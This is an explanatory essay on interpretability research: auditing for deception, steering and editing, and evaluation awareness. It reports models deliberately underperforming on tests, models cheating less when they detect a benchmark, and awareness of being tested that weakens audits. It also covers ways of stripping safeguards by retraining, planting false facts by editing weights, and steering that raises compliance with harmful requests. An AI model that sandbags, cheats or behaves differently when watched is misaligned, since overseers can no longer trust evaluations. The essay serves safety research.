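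The outputs usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. The autoencoder's descriptions stated the causal link for only 0.6 per cent of the true claims. Karvonen and colleagues think this explains why the same tools do better on planted quirks. If a model keeps representing submarines when nobody has mentioned them, the odd concept reveals the quirk. The parameter names that misled Gemma, by contrast, were already in the prompt.

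This is strong evidence that the tools can help explain a known behaviour, but finding an unknown one is a different task. The test also had to leave out behaviours whose causes nobody can check by editing the prompt, which are the behaviours where developers most need to look inside the model. The tools may be better at suggesting ideas, but in one test, language models often suggested the right cause from a description of the behaviour alone. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had helped researchers discover why a model behaved oddly. They described only the behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. The published cause was among the first three in at least 60 per cent of attempts.

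### Can an audit rule out deception?

Many people hope interpretability can provide more than ideas, because it should be much harder for a deceptive AI to fake its internal processing than its answers. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, used to believe that interpretability was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he argued that people held behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability could not meet either.

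Nanda's most important objection is that it is hard to prove a negative. Nobody knows whether understanding 90, 99 or 99.99 per cent of a model would be enough to rule out a deception circuit. Models also seem to contain a long tail of half-learned rules and special cases that are hard to describe simply. Nanda guesses that important abilities such as deception are in the part of the model that is easier to describe, but he is not sure.

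One reader replied that 99.9 per cent would be enough, because a developer could run only the understood part and discard the rest, along with anything hiding in it. Another answered that explanations so far had accounted for at most about 20 to 50 per cent of even the tiny parts of models researchers had tried to explain. Nanda added that something could also hide in the part an SAE does reproduce, such as in the exact strengths of features whose labels look harmless.

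He still thinks the work is worth funding, because a flawed check can add to other flawed checks. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 models hide a dangerous objective, and an audit catches half of them but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the clean ones. It flags 95 models, of which 50 are dangerous, so a flagged model has a 53 per cent chance of being dangerous, up from 10 per cent. A model that passes still has a 5.5 per cent chance of being dangerous. A developer would therefore have good reason to delay a flagged model, but could take little reassurance from a pass.

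An audit's value also depends on whether it catches models that other checks miss. One reader suspected that asking a model about its goals works so well in experiments because researchers do little to polish what their test models say. Companies train their chatbots much harder to sound friendly, so what a real product says could differ more from what it represents internally. Sheshadri and colleagues cite some evidence that querying has limits. In one experiment, teams who could only query the models failed to identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming on tests.

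Nanda has since moved further from the goal of complete understanding. Wiblin, who interviewed him in 2025 for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that Nanda considers the field's most ambitious vision probably dead. In the interview, Nanda called himself "a big convert to probes". In December he explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that his team now preferred work it could test on current models. His change of mind is evidence against trying to list everything a model represents, but not against read-side methods in general.

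### Should auditing come first?

The case for prioritising auditing assumes that it offers defenders something they cannot easily get elsewhere. So far, experiments with SAEs support this only weakly. In *AuditBench*, a helper that wrote varied prompts raised the agent's success rate by up to 22.5 percentage points, while the tools that used a model's internals added 6.7 points on the easiest models and nothing reliable on the others. Karvonen and colleagues' method of editing prompts and watching the answers costs one or two dollars per behaviour. It also works without the weights, so journalists and outside researchers can use it.

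Query tools can also be misused. Writing the first words of a model's answer can draw out text the model would not otherwise produce, which helps auditors but also helps people seeking forbidden instructions. A funder can reasonably consider that feature lists seem harder to abuse, but has to weigh this against how little they have helped auditors find.

Listing looks more promising when the auditor has a trusted version of the model to compare with. Szablewski and colleagues got their best results this way, and the crosscoder that exposed Qwen's censorship feature also worked by comparison. Comparison would suit an audit of a public model that a supplier has trained further. An overseer who suspects that a model gradually became deceptive during its original training has no trusted version. Earlier checkpoints might help, but the problem could already be present in them.

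Cheap AI labour could also make the original plan practical, because agents could read every entry on a list of millions, which no human team could do. Nanda mentions this as one of the strange strategies that large numbers of AI researchers would make possible, though he would give them other work first. Reading the whole list would still not reveal features that the SAE had missed.

Developers could make a clean audit more informative by measuring how much their auditors miss. They could plant harmless behaviours in some copies of the model, leave other copies untouched, and report how many behaviours the auditors found and how often they wrongly flagged an untouched copy. The results from Szablewski and colleagues suggest that developers should plant the behaviours in several ways. If auditors found nine out of ten behaviours taught through documents but only two out of ten taught through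 distillation, a developer worried about a natural flaw should plan around the lower figure.

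## Who gains from steering and editing methods?

When an audit finds a flaw, someone has to deal with it. Steering and editing are obvious ways to do that, but they are also the methods people worry about most, because attackers can use them too. How much either side gains depends on what it could already do by other means.

### What attackers could already do

People have stripped safeguards from open-weight models using published work on how models represent refusal. How much this work helped them matters for research priorities, because anyone who has the weights can also remove the safeguards by retraining the model.

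Retraining a model to remove its safeguards was already cheap. In a 2023 paper, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish reported undoing the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200, after which it refused only about 1 per cent of harmful requests. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that safety training often suppresses dangerous abilities without removing them, so later training on an unrelated task can unintentionally restore them.

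Attackers could therefore probably get most of the benefit of new refusal research from other sources. A new method might still save time or require less skill, but only one person has to remove a model's refusals. Once that person uploads the altered copy, everyone else can download it. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) studied more than 8,000 online repositories of open-weight models with altered safeguards. Twenty of the altered models complied with about 80 per cent of unsafe requests on average, compared with about 20 per cent for unaltered models. The number of repositories shows that there is demand for such models, but not how many fewer there would be if nobody had published on refusal.

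Published work on refusal would help attackers more if developers learned to make refusals that survive retraining. It would help them little against a model that never learned the dangerous material, because removing a refusal only exposes what the model has already learned.

Planting false facts is a different case. Barez and colleagues warn that editing can insert them as readily as correct them, and that the more precise the methods become, the easier it is to do this unnoticed. ROME, an editing method from 2022, shows why precision matters. It looks for the layer that stores an association and adds a small correction to that layer's weights, W:

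W′ = W + uvᵀ

For an input x, the layer's output changes by u multiplied by the dot product of v and x, which measures how well x matches v. If the input for the targeted fact has a match of 1, it gets the full correction. An input with a match of 0 is unaffected, but one with a match of 0.3 gets 30 per cent of a correction meant for something else. Early methods such as ROME damaged models' general abilities, and Barez and colleagues report that newer ones have largely reduced the damage. Defenders want that improvement, but it also removes some of the signs a user could use to detect tampering.

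Retraining is a clumsier way to do this. The experiment that Fortune reported took 64,000 examples to change how a model described China's government, and an attacker who wants one false answer would prefer to leave everything else unchanged. Research on editing may therefore help attackers more than research on refusal does. But the attacker also has to get people to use the altered copy. A user who compares the file's digital fingerprint with the one the original developer published will notice any change to the weights, however precise.

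### Models that suspect a test

Defenders have a harder time finding substitutes when a model can tell it is being tested. In 96 per cent of runs in a pre-release test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its thoughts. The institute's own post, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), says that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

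For the Mythos 5.2 system card, Anthropic's published report on the model's testing, an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores whether the model's awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice. This is a stricter measure than whether the model considered that it might be in a test. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, 43 per cent of transcripts met that standard, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, including whether it made the behaviour better or worse.

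A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can change its behaviour a lot. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task designed to tempt them into cheating, then added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs without the line and 7 per cent with it. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

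If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, an audit can miss most of its misbehaviour in ordinary use. A model might misbehave in 5 per cent of ordinary tasks but never when it suspects a test. An audit of 1,000 tasks should then turn up about 50 incidents if the model never suspects a test, but only about two if it suspects one in 96 per cent of the tasks.

Auditors can't solve this by discarding the transcripts in which a model mentions being tested. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 says that such awareness is significant and "not always verbalized". This awareness can also be most common in the scenarios where auditors most need evidence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that, in an earlier model, Mythos Preview, private suspicion of a test appeared in about 29 per cent of transcripts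 and spiked in scenarios about resisting shutdown and working with high autonomy.

An auditor can steer a model against a direction associated with being tested, so that the model is less likely to detect the test when the auditor runs it. Google DeepMind's interpretability team recommends this as a complement to more realistic tests. The team expects realistic tests to help in the short term but fail once models can detect them.

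Hua, Qin and colleagues tried this in 2025 on a model whose ordinary behaviour they knew. They trained it on documents saying that it adds type hints (optional notes on what kind of data a program uses) to its code during tests but not in real use. Further training strengthened the habit. When they steered the model with a vector computed before any of this training, it wrote code as if it were in real use, even when the prompt contained a cue it had learned to associate with tests. An auditor could therefore use a vector from an earlier version of a model that had not yet learned to behave differently under testing. But a planted habit about type hints is much simpler than a model's natural suspicion that it is being tested, which may have many sources.

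Anthropic has used the technique on real products. When it suppressed test awareness in Mythos Preview, the model cooperated more with misuse, but the effects on deception and power-seeking were limited, according to the summary *Evaluation Awareness*. In Claude Opus 4.7, the same kind of intervention increased deception more than it had in earlier models. Much of the good behaviour survived, which makes it harder to dismiss audits as measuring only behaviour put on for the test. But steering may weaken the awareness without removing it, so these results don't show what a model would do if it had no suspicion of being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) still lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

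Misusers gain little from steering a model to believe it is in real use. Someone with an open-weight model can get what they want more directly by retraining it. A dishonest developer might want the opposite effect, so that a model behaves its best while outsiders test it, but peralice got that effect from Fable 5.2 with one sentence in the prompt. Auditors get most of the benefit that steering adds over other methods, because a model's suspicion that it is being tested is easy to raise without steering but hard to reduce.

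That value depends on access to a model's internals. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for AI developers, argues that outside evaluators need this access, including for steering, to counter test awareness. Without it, only the developer can run these audits, and the public has to rely on the developer's account of them. Outsiders can study how a model behaves after release, but harm may already have happened by then.

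### Steering models in everyday use

A developer could also steer a model while customers are using it. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) ran one of the clearest early tests of the drawbacks in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*. They tried to make Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini refuse dangerous requests more often. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features and found that fewer than 100 were active on at least two tokens while the model refused a single dangerous request. They chose the one that most consistently increased refusals and held it at a high value in every conversation.

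The table compares two strengths of steering with an ordinary instruction telling the model to consider safety before it answers.

| Measure | Unchanged | Instruction | Feature held at 10 | Feature held at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Safe prompts refused | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Success of attacks spread over several messages | 55.9% | 29.4% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
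| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

At the stronger setting, the model refused nearly all unsafe prompts but also about two-thirds of safe ones. MMLU is a multiple-choice test with four options, so a score of 36 per cent is not far above guessing. The model never refused a question on the knowledge and mathematics tests, so its scores fell because steering had damaged abilities with no obvious connection to refusal, not because it refused too often.

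The instruction was less effective on single prompts, but it did better against attacks spread over several messages and barely affected the other scores. It also required no knowledge of the model's internals. Barez and colleagues likewise note that prompting often works better than steering, although instructions can become less effective in long conversations. Defenders, too, have substitutes for steering, and a one-sentence instruction was a strong one in 2024.

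Phi-3 Mini was a small model, and the steering was crude because it was applied to every token of every conversation. O'Brien and colleagues mention steering only under certain conditions as a proposed remedy. If a probe triggered the steering and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless requests, only that 1 per cent would suffer the side effects, but the model would not be steered during attacks that the probe missed.

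Another remedy is to limit how far an activation can move. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *The Assistant Axis* (2026) with a direction that tracks how far a model has drifted from its usual character as an assistant. The system pulls back only activations that leave the normal range. In open-weight models, this roughly halved the rate of harmful answers to attacks that ask the model to play a role, with little loss of performance on general tests. Such a limit is more promising than constant steering, but someone who downloads the model can leave it out.

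Customers may not know when a developer is steering a model. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it announced in the system card that in a narrow set of cases it would steer the model, without telling the user, to avoid helping people develop frontier models. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic changed this within 48 hours after a strongly negative reaction. The system now switches visibly to a different model. Hidden steering favours the developer over the public, because a customer who gets a poor answer cannot tell whether the model is incapable or deliberately restricted. A hidden instruction could have much the same effect, so the problem is more the secrecy than the method.

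### Effects on unrelated safeguards

Steering can also weaken a model's safeguards unintentionally. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters towards traits such as openness, sycophancy and self-awareness. They measured how often each model complied with 100 harmful requests, both as written and with two simple attack templates.

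Depending on the trait, steering raised the success rate of attacks by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. Without an attack template, most changes were smaller than 15 points. But steering one 14-billion-parameter Qwen model towards self-awareness raised its compliance with harmful requests from 4 per cent to 42 per cent, and combining the steering with a simple attack raised it to 80 per cent.

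Steering models towards sycophancy made them more compliant in general, so it is unsurprising that they also complied with more harmful requests. Less intuitively, steering them towards coordinating with other AI systems made them harder to attack, even though that sounds like a trait a safety team would want to avoid.

A steering vector's direction explained its effect on attacks better than its meaning did. Li and colleagues compared each vector with the model's refusal direction using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposites. Vectors that pointed partly against refusal made attacks easier, while those that pointed partly along it made attacks harder. In five of the six models, cosine similarity explained at least 85 per cent of the variation in the vectors' effects on one type of attack, but it explained almost none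 in the smallest model.

When Li and colleagues removed the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction, the vector's effect on safety shrank, which is good evidence that the overlap caused at least part of the problem. A later paper, *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026), finds that correcting for any single known direction is not enough to isolate the harmful part of a vector, but that this part can be separated from the useful part. A company that steers its chatbot's tone could therefore keep the tone and lose less safety, if it tests for the side effect.

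The finding also complicates audits that suppress test awareness. If the vector for test awareness overlaps with refusal, steering could make a model cooperate with misuse even if test awareness had never affected its behaviour. The results for Mythos Preview fit this explanation, because cooperation with misuse rose while deception and power-seeking changed little. But the same results could occur if the model refuses more when it suspects a test. An auditor could separate the two explanations by removing the overlap with refusal from the vector and steering again, or by steering just as strongly in unrelated directions to see whether cooperation with misuse also rises. The rise in deception in Opus 4.7 is harder to attribute to weaker refusals.

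### Removing dangerous knowledge

Removing knowledge is the most ambitious change a developer can make to a model before releasing its weights, because users cannot extract information that the weights no longer contain.

Barez and colleagues' method, PISCES, uses an SAE to do this. The developer first picks the features associated with a forbidden subject, such as biological toxins. Part of each layer produces its output by adding a fixed set of vectors in different amounts. PISCES runs each relevant vector through the SAE, finds which of the chosen features it contains, sets those features to negative values and writes the altered vector back into the weights. Vectors without those features stay the same. In tests, accuracy on the targeted subjects fell close to the level of guessing, while the model kept its general abilities.

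If the SAE overlooks a feature specific to one toxin, the method misses it too, and the model's knowledge of that toxin may survive the edit. Barez and colleagues warn that some of the knowledge may remain accessible through particular prompts, without any sign that the edit failed. A developer who tests only with obvious questions could release a model that still answers less obvious ones.

Filtering the training data is a strong substitute for editing and has held up against heavy retraining, but it requires training the model again from the start. Editing is much cheaper for a developer who discovers a problem late. Neither approach helps much if the model can search the internet, since it can look up the missing information.

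A censor can use the same methods. Users of an open-weight model can turn down a censorship feature, but if a state had a historical event erased from the weights, steering could not bring it back. Users could restore the event by retraining the model on accurate text, but only if they knew it was missing.

### Repair without detection

To edit a model, a defender must know what to change, so editing offers little protection against a backdoor that no efficient test can find. Goldwasser coauthored the 2022 proof that such backdoors exist. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), which she wrote with Shafer and other colleagues, shows that a defender who knows something about what the correct answers look like can sometimes neutralise a backdoor without finding it.

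An older trick from computer science illustrates the idea. Suppose a model should multiply any whole number from 0 to 100 by 7 and give the remainder after dividing by 101. For 13, the correct answer is 91. An attacker has planted a wrong answer for 13, and the defender does not know which input is affected. To find the answer for 13, the defender picks a random number, say 40, and asks about 53 (13 + 40) and 40 instead. The model answers 68 and 78. The difference is −10, which equals 91 when counting in a cycle of 101. Both questions look random, so they are unlikely to hit the planted error. The defender repeats this with other random numbers and takes the most common result.

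This works because multiplication lets the defender reconstruct one answer from two others. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved related results for problems whose correct answers closely follow a linear or polynomial formula. They also gave a method that needs more computation but removes every backdoor at once when a few strong repeating patterns dominate the correct answers.

Nobody knows a formula like this for good answers to ordinary questions, so the result does not yet protect a chatbot. The method might suit a model that predicts a number from a table of measurements. It needs only to query the model, with no access to its weights or activations, so although the result supports repair as a goal, it gives no reason to fund steering or editing in particular.

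Whether a method that changes a model's internals helps attackers or defenders more depends on the access it requires and what alternatives are available.

| Method | Main user | Access needed | Substitute available | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing refusals | Misuser of an open-weight model | Weights | Cheap retraining, or a copy that someone else has altered | Altered models are common; the added contribution of published research is unmeasured in those counts |
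| Planting a false fact | Someone distributing an altered model | Weights | Retraining, which is less precise | Barez and colleagues report that newer editing methods have fewer side effects |
| Suppressing test awareness | Developer, or an outside evaluator with access | Activations | More realistic tests and monitoring after release | Worked on a model with a planted habit; mixed changes in Claude models |
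| Steering towards refusal | Developer of a hosted model | Activations | Instructions in the prompt | In Phi-3 Mini, many more refusals but large losses of ability |
| Limiting activations | Developer of a hosted model | Activations | Instructions and filters | Roughly halved harmful answers to role-play attacks |
| Removing knowledge | Developer releasing a model, or a censor | Weights and an SAE | Filtering the training data | Near-guessing accuracy on targeted subjects, with possible remnants |
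| Repair without detection | Anyone who can query the model | None beyond queries | Retraining on trusted data | Proofs for problems with a simple known structure |

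## Can researchers learn to read a model without learning to change it?

Because attackers can also use steering and editing, a cautious funder might pay only for methods that inspect models. One reply, which combines arguments from several people, is that researchers can't learn to read a model without also learning to change it. The argument is that anyone can take the direction that a probe finds and add it to the activations, and that researchers can trust a reading only after they have changed the model and seen the effect they predicted. On this view, neglecting methods that change models delays defenders more than attackers.

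The broadest version of the idea comes from a 2023 post, *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* In it, a contributor who signed as Lucius argued that aligning a model and detecting deception in it would take far more understanding than the field had. Researchers might need to know enough to write a language model by hand in C, with no training, that performs about as well as GPT-2. Lucius expected that anyone who understood that much could probably also make models far more capable. A commenter called neural network theory "all one tech tree", a term for the order in which strategy game players unlock technologies, and compared it to quantum mechanics, which has no separate branches for reactors and bombs. The commenter thought some discoveries might help alignment a little more than capabilities, but that people would often learn which ones only years after publication.

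Both were writing about alignment and capabilities, and neither claimed that a probe is as risky as a steering method. Hobbhahn and Chan, who wrote the post, thought probing seemed less risky than more foundational work.

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, John Wentworth links reading a model more directly to changing it, proposing to "just retarget the search". He assumes that an advanced AI contains a general process for finding plans, which can work towards different goals, and that its internal concepts resemble human ones. With very good interpretability tools, a developer would find the AI's concept of the intended goal, such as doing what the user wants, then find the planning process and rewire it to pursue that concept. Most of this work is reading, and the rewiring is a short last step. Wentworth does not think the method is robust enough to try on a superintelligence,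 because someone still has to choose the right goal and a slightly wrong one could be disastrous.

Readers doubted that real models would have a planning process so easy to redirect. One cited the chess engine Stockfish, which searches through possible moves but relies on rules of thumb and stored endgames that only help it win. If someone told it to collect as many pawns as possible, most of that knowledge would be useless. Wentworth replied that a general planner can generate its own rules of thumb. In a maze, for instance, the straight-line distance to the exit helps the planner choose which path to try first, wherever the exit is.

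Another objection was that retargeting cannot use weak interpretability tools, while other safety methods can. In a debate between two AIs, for example, one could point to evidence that its opponent was thinking about making a pathogen. A judge could act on that evidence without knowing how to rewire either AI. So partial understanding may help defenders long before researchers fully understand a model, even if full understanding would let them rewrite it.

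### A concept that a probe detects but nobody controls

A small calculation shows why reading and writing can come apart. Suppose that a layer computes only two numbers for a sentence, and that a probe for formality has learned the direction v = (0.6, 0.8). For a sentence with activations h = (1, 2), the probe's reading is:

v·h = 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2

A researcher steers the model towards formality by adding v to the activations, which become (1.6, 2.8). The reading rises to 3.2. So far, the same direction has served for both reading and writing.

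But the later layers, which determine the model's words, may respond to a different direction. Suppose they respond only to w = (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to v. Before the steering, their input is 0.8 × 1 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.4. Afterwards it is 0.8 × 1.6 − 0.6 × 2.8, which is also −0.4. The steering therefore doesn't change what the model writes, even though the probe's formality score is much higher. A team that used this probe to check its own steering would wrongly conclude that the steering had worked.

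Adding w instead of v changes the activations to (1.8, 1.4), raises the later layers' input from −0.4 to 0.6, and leaves the probe's reading at 2.2. Someone could therefore change the model's tone without affecting the probe's score.

A probe can learn a direction like v because it learns whatever separates its training examples. If the formal examples are mostly legal letters, v may track legal vocabulary, while the model uses w to set its own tone. Usually the two directions partly overlap. If their cosine similarity is 0.12, adding one unit of v moves the later layers' input only 0.12 units along w. The researcher would have to add about eight times as much of v to get the effect of steering along w, and most of that change would be in other directions, which might damage the text.

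### Experiments on detection and control

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, gave each SAE feature an input score and an output score to see how often the two roles coincide. Both scores use the twenty tokens that the feature's direction would promote most if it fed straight into the model's output. The input score is the share of the feature's strongest activations that occur on one of those tokens. For the output score, they turned the feature up while the model continued the neutral phrase "In my experience," and measured how much more likely the top-ranked token from the list became.

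The researchers scored 6,800 randomly chosen features from two Gemma 2 models. In the first half of each model's layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Few features scored high on both. One early feature responded to the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. When the researchers turned it up strongly, the model repeated the word "school", as if continuing from "primary". A late feature for hair had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. When they turned it up by the right amount, the model wrote a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

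These scores depend on particular words, so they are less informative about features for abstract concepts such as deception. The separation also has exceptions. Kialy and colleagues found their slang features by reading and then steered with them successfully.

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) found a sharper gap in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*. They put 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 about real ones to Gemma 2 2B. From the fifth layer on, a probe could tell the two sets apart perfectly. The probe probably didn't rely only on odd-looking names, because another detector could also separate obscure real things from famous ones. Yet the model made up answers to about 70 per cent of the questions about invented things.

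The researchers tried to use the signals they had detected to make the model refuse. The difference between the average activations for invented and real things gave a direction that detected invented things perfectly, but adding it made the model refuse less often. Turning up an SAE feature that was active for 88 per cent of the invented names and none of the real ones had no effect on refusals, even at fifty times its usual strength. A third detection direction, built from the model's output weights for cautious openings such as "Unfortunately", cut made-up answers from about 70 to about 40 per cent. Its cosine similarity with the direction that promotes refusal was 0.12. Control was weak partly because the model's tendency to copy the name in the question dominated its output, so "Norlandia" led it to predict "Nor" whether or not it had detected that the place was invented.

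Gemma normally wraps data in formatting marks, and for this simpler behaviour a single direction, taken from the model's output weights, both detected the marks and removed them from every test answer. But this result depended partly on which detector the researchers chose. When they built another detector for the marks from activations, it was nearly perpendicular to the first. Their first and third detectors for invented things were also nearly perpendicular, although both worked almost perfectly. Many directions can detect the same concept, so a low cosine between one of them and the steering direction does not mean that the concept is hard to steer. Galeone and colleagues tested whether the cosine could predict how hard a concept is to steer and concluded that it could not.

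A model may represent a concept without using it to make a particular decision. When gambling, people tend to take more risks after a paper loss than after one they have settled. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) used 756 pairs of prompts to compute a direction for this distinction in Gemma 3 4B, and the direction separated the two cases in new prompts. They then steered the model along it while asking how much it would bet, up to 1,000 Swiss francs. The median change was zero at every steering strength. The average bet rose by 7 francs when they steered towards settled losses and by 12 when they steered equally hard towards paper losses, so the direction did not control how much risk the model took.

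The model may not use this distinction when it bets, or the researchers may have steered at the wrong layer or token. A failed intervention does not show which. Although steering did not reliably affect the bets, it had a small effect when the model was asked directly whether an account was settled. At the strongest positive setting, "settled" answers rose, as expected, from 14 to 20 per cent.

### Turning a detector into a steering tool

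If reading and writing are separate skills, a funder might hope that read-side research gives little away. That depends on how hard it is to get from one to the other. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, worked out what a detector lacks. They measured a concept's strength as the total probability the model gives to words that express it. For a small push along a direction, the change in that probability is approximately a product:

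change in concept = capacity × responsiveness × alignment

Capacity is how much the push changes the model's output overall. In the two-number example, v has a capacity of zero because the later layers don't use it. Alignment is the correlation between the changes in the output and the words that express the concept. A push that mostly promotes unrelated words can have high capacity but poor alignment.

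Responsiveness depends on the text so far. If the concept's words have a combined probability of q, their responsiveness is √(q(1 − q)), which is 0.5 when q is one half and about 0.01 when q is one in ten thousand. If other factors are equal, the same push has a fiftieth of the effect in the second case. A steering vector for slang can therefore work well in a chat between friends but barely affect a tax form, where slang is unlikely.

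Shafran and Geva tested this with 50 concepts on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They steered the models along each concept's direction on thousands of passages of web text and compared cases where each factor was high with cases where it was low. Low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84 per cent, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95 per cent. Low alignment could reverse the effect, so that pushing towards a concept suppressed it. Most of the models' sensitivity was concentrated in the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions, about 1 per cent of the dimensions, and ordinary probes are not trained to stay within them.

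They therefore built "causal probes", which detect a concept using directions that affect the model's output. For each concept, they found the 128 directions that affected the output most, then trained a probe as usual but moved it back into the space spanned by those directions after every training step. The median steering score, which combines the strength of the concept with the fluency of the text, rose by 17 per cent for Llama, 23 for Mistral, 57 for Qwen and 118 for Gemma. Median detection accuracy fell from 93.8 to 90.4 per cent.

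That loss is small for steering but matters more for monitoring, because the error rate rises from 6.2 to 9.6 per cent, or about 55 per cent more mistakes. A company would do better to use separate directions for monitoring and steering, so work on better monitors does not automatically produce better steering.

But anyone with the model's weights can make the conversion with little effort. Causal probes need no new examples and only require calculating how the output changes when the activations change. Arad and colleagues' output score is simpler still, because it takes one run of the model per feature and no examples of the concept. They used it to discard features that barely affected the output, then tested the rest on AxBench, a benchmark for steering. AxBench scores run from 0 to 2 and combine how well the output expresses the concept, how fluent it is, and how well it follows the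 user's instructions.

| Method on Gemma 2 9B | Score at layer 20 | Score at layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as AxBench's creators reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, unfiltered, in Arad and colleagues' rerun | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with the strictest filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe the result as a two- to threefold improvement, which is roughly right relative to the scores AxBench reported. Relative to their own unfiltered rerun, the gain was 86 per cent at one layer and 21 per cent at the other. Even with the filter, a plain request in the prompt did about twice as well.

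Galeone and colleagues tried another conversion by rotating their third detection direction 15 degrees towards the refusal direction and steering with the result on a new set of questions. Refusals rose from 40 to 73 per cent for obviously invented things and from 13 to 60 per cent for plausible ones, such as a treaty that never existed. The model wrongly refused only one of 55 questions about real things. However, these increases are relative to no steering. In an earlier test on 20 invented things, the model refused 17 times with the unrotated direction and 18 times with the rotated one, so the rotation may have added very little.

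Given these results, it is hard to keep people who can read a model from steering it. The results also suggest that published detectors give these people little extra help with steering. In Shafran and Geva's tests, causal probes often steered about as well as the difference between a model's average activations on two contrasting sets of examples. A misuser with an open-weight model and such examples could compute that difference without a detector.

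Someone who believes in a single tech tree could object that a probe doesn't provide any understanding of a language model, and certainly not enough to write one by hand. A complete explanation of a model does seem to show how to change it as well. For example, Gross and colleagues' tiny models pick the largest of four numbers by giving larger numbers more weight. Anyone who knows this can see how to sabotage such a model, since reversing the sign of the scores behind those weights should make it pick the smallest number.

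The claim that reading and writing use the same object is therefore most convincing for verification, which relies on explanations like this one, and least convincing for probes and anomaly detectors, which can work without any explanation. If a funder wants research on reading models that reveals as little as possible about how to change them, probes and anomaly detectors are better choices than complete reverse engineering, although a complete explanation would help defenders much more if anyone achieved it.

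### What an intervention adds to a reading

Probes learn correlations, and the claim that researchers need to intervene on a model before they can trust a reading starts from this weakness. Similarly, a barometer's needle predicts storms, but moving the needle does not cause one. The prediction also fails if someone carries the barometer up a mountain, where the pressure is lower whatever the weather. A formality probe trained on legal letters may likewise fail on a formal wedding invitation.

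*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims about models into three levels taken from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, using refusal as an example. If a probe predicts from a layer's activations whether a model will refuse, the information is present in that layer, but the model may not use it, because an earlier part of the model could be causing both the activations and the refusal. If researchers change the activations and the model refuses more often, they have evidence that the change affects refusal on the prompts they tested. The highest level concerns a single event, such as whether a particular change would have stopped a jailbreak that succeeded. To answer that, researchers also have to specify what would have stayed the same.

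Interventions can reveal errors that don't show up in correlations. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether features that look separate can also be controlled separately. The researchers generated over 380,000 sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject, and trained several kinds of SAE on two models' activations for those sentences. The features looked separate by correlation, because most responded to only one concept. But when the researchers turned up the feature that best matched a concept, unrelated concepts changed too. On average, the intended concept changed 0.25 to 0.84 times as much as all the unrelated concepts combined, depending on the model and the SAE.

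An auditor who saw only the correlations might assume that removing a feature for positive sentiment would change nothing else. The test probably exaggerates the problem, because the researchers mainly chose features that detected a concept well, and Arad and colleagues' results suggest that such features often steer a model poorly. But auditors would have the same difficulty, because they usually label features by what activates them.

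In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) propose intervention as a standard test of an explanation. If a feature stands for references to Paris, turning it up should make the model mention Paris more often. They tested four models this way on 210 open-ended prompts, such as a request for a favourite joke. Results varied between features and between models. For simple concepts, interventions based on the logit lens worked better than those based on SAEs or probes. The researchers suggest that the probes had learned accidental correlations and that many SAE features were mislabelled. Strong interventions also tended to make the text incoherent, and prompting the model worked better than intervening.

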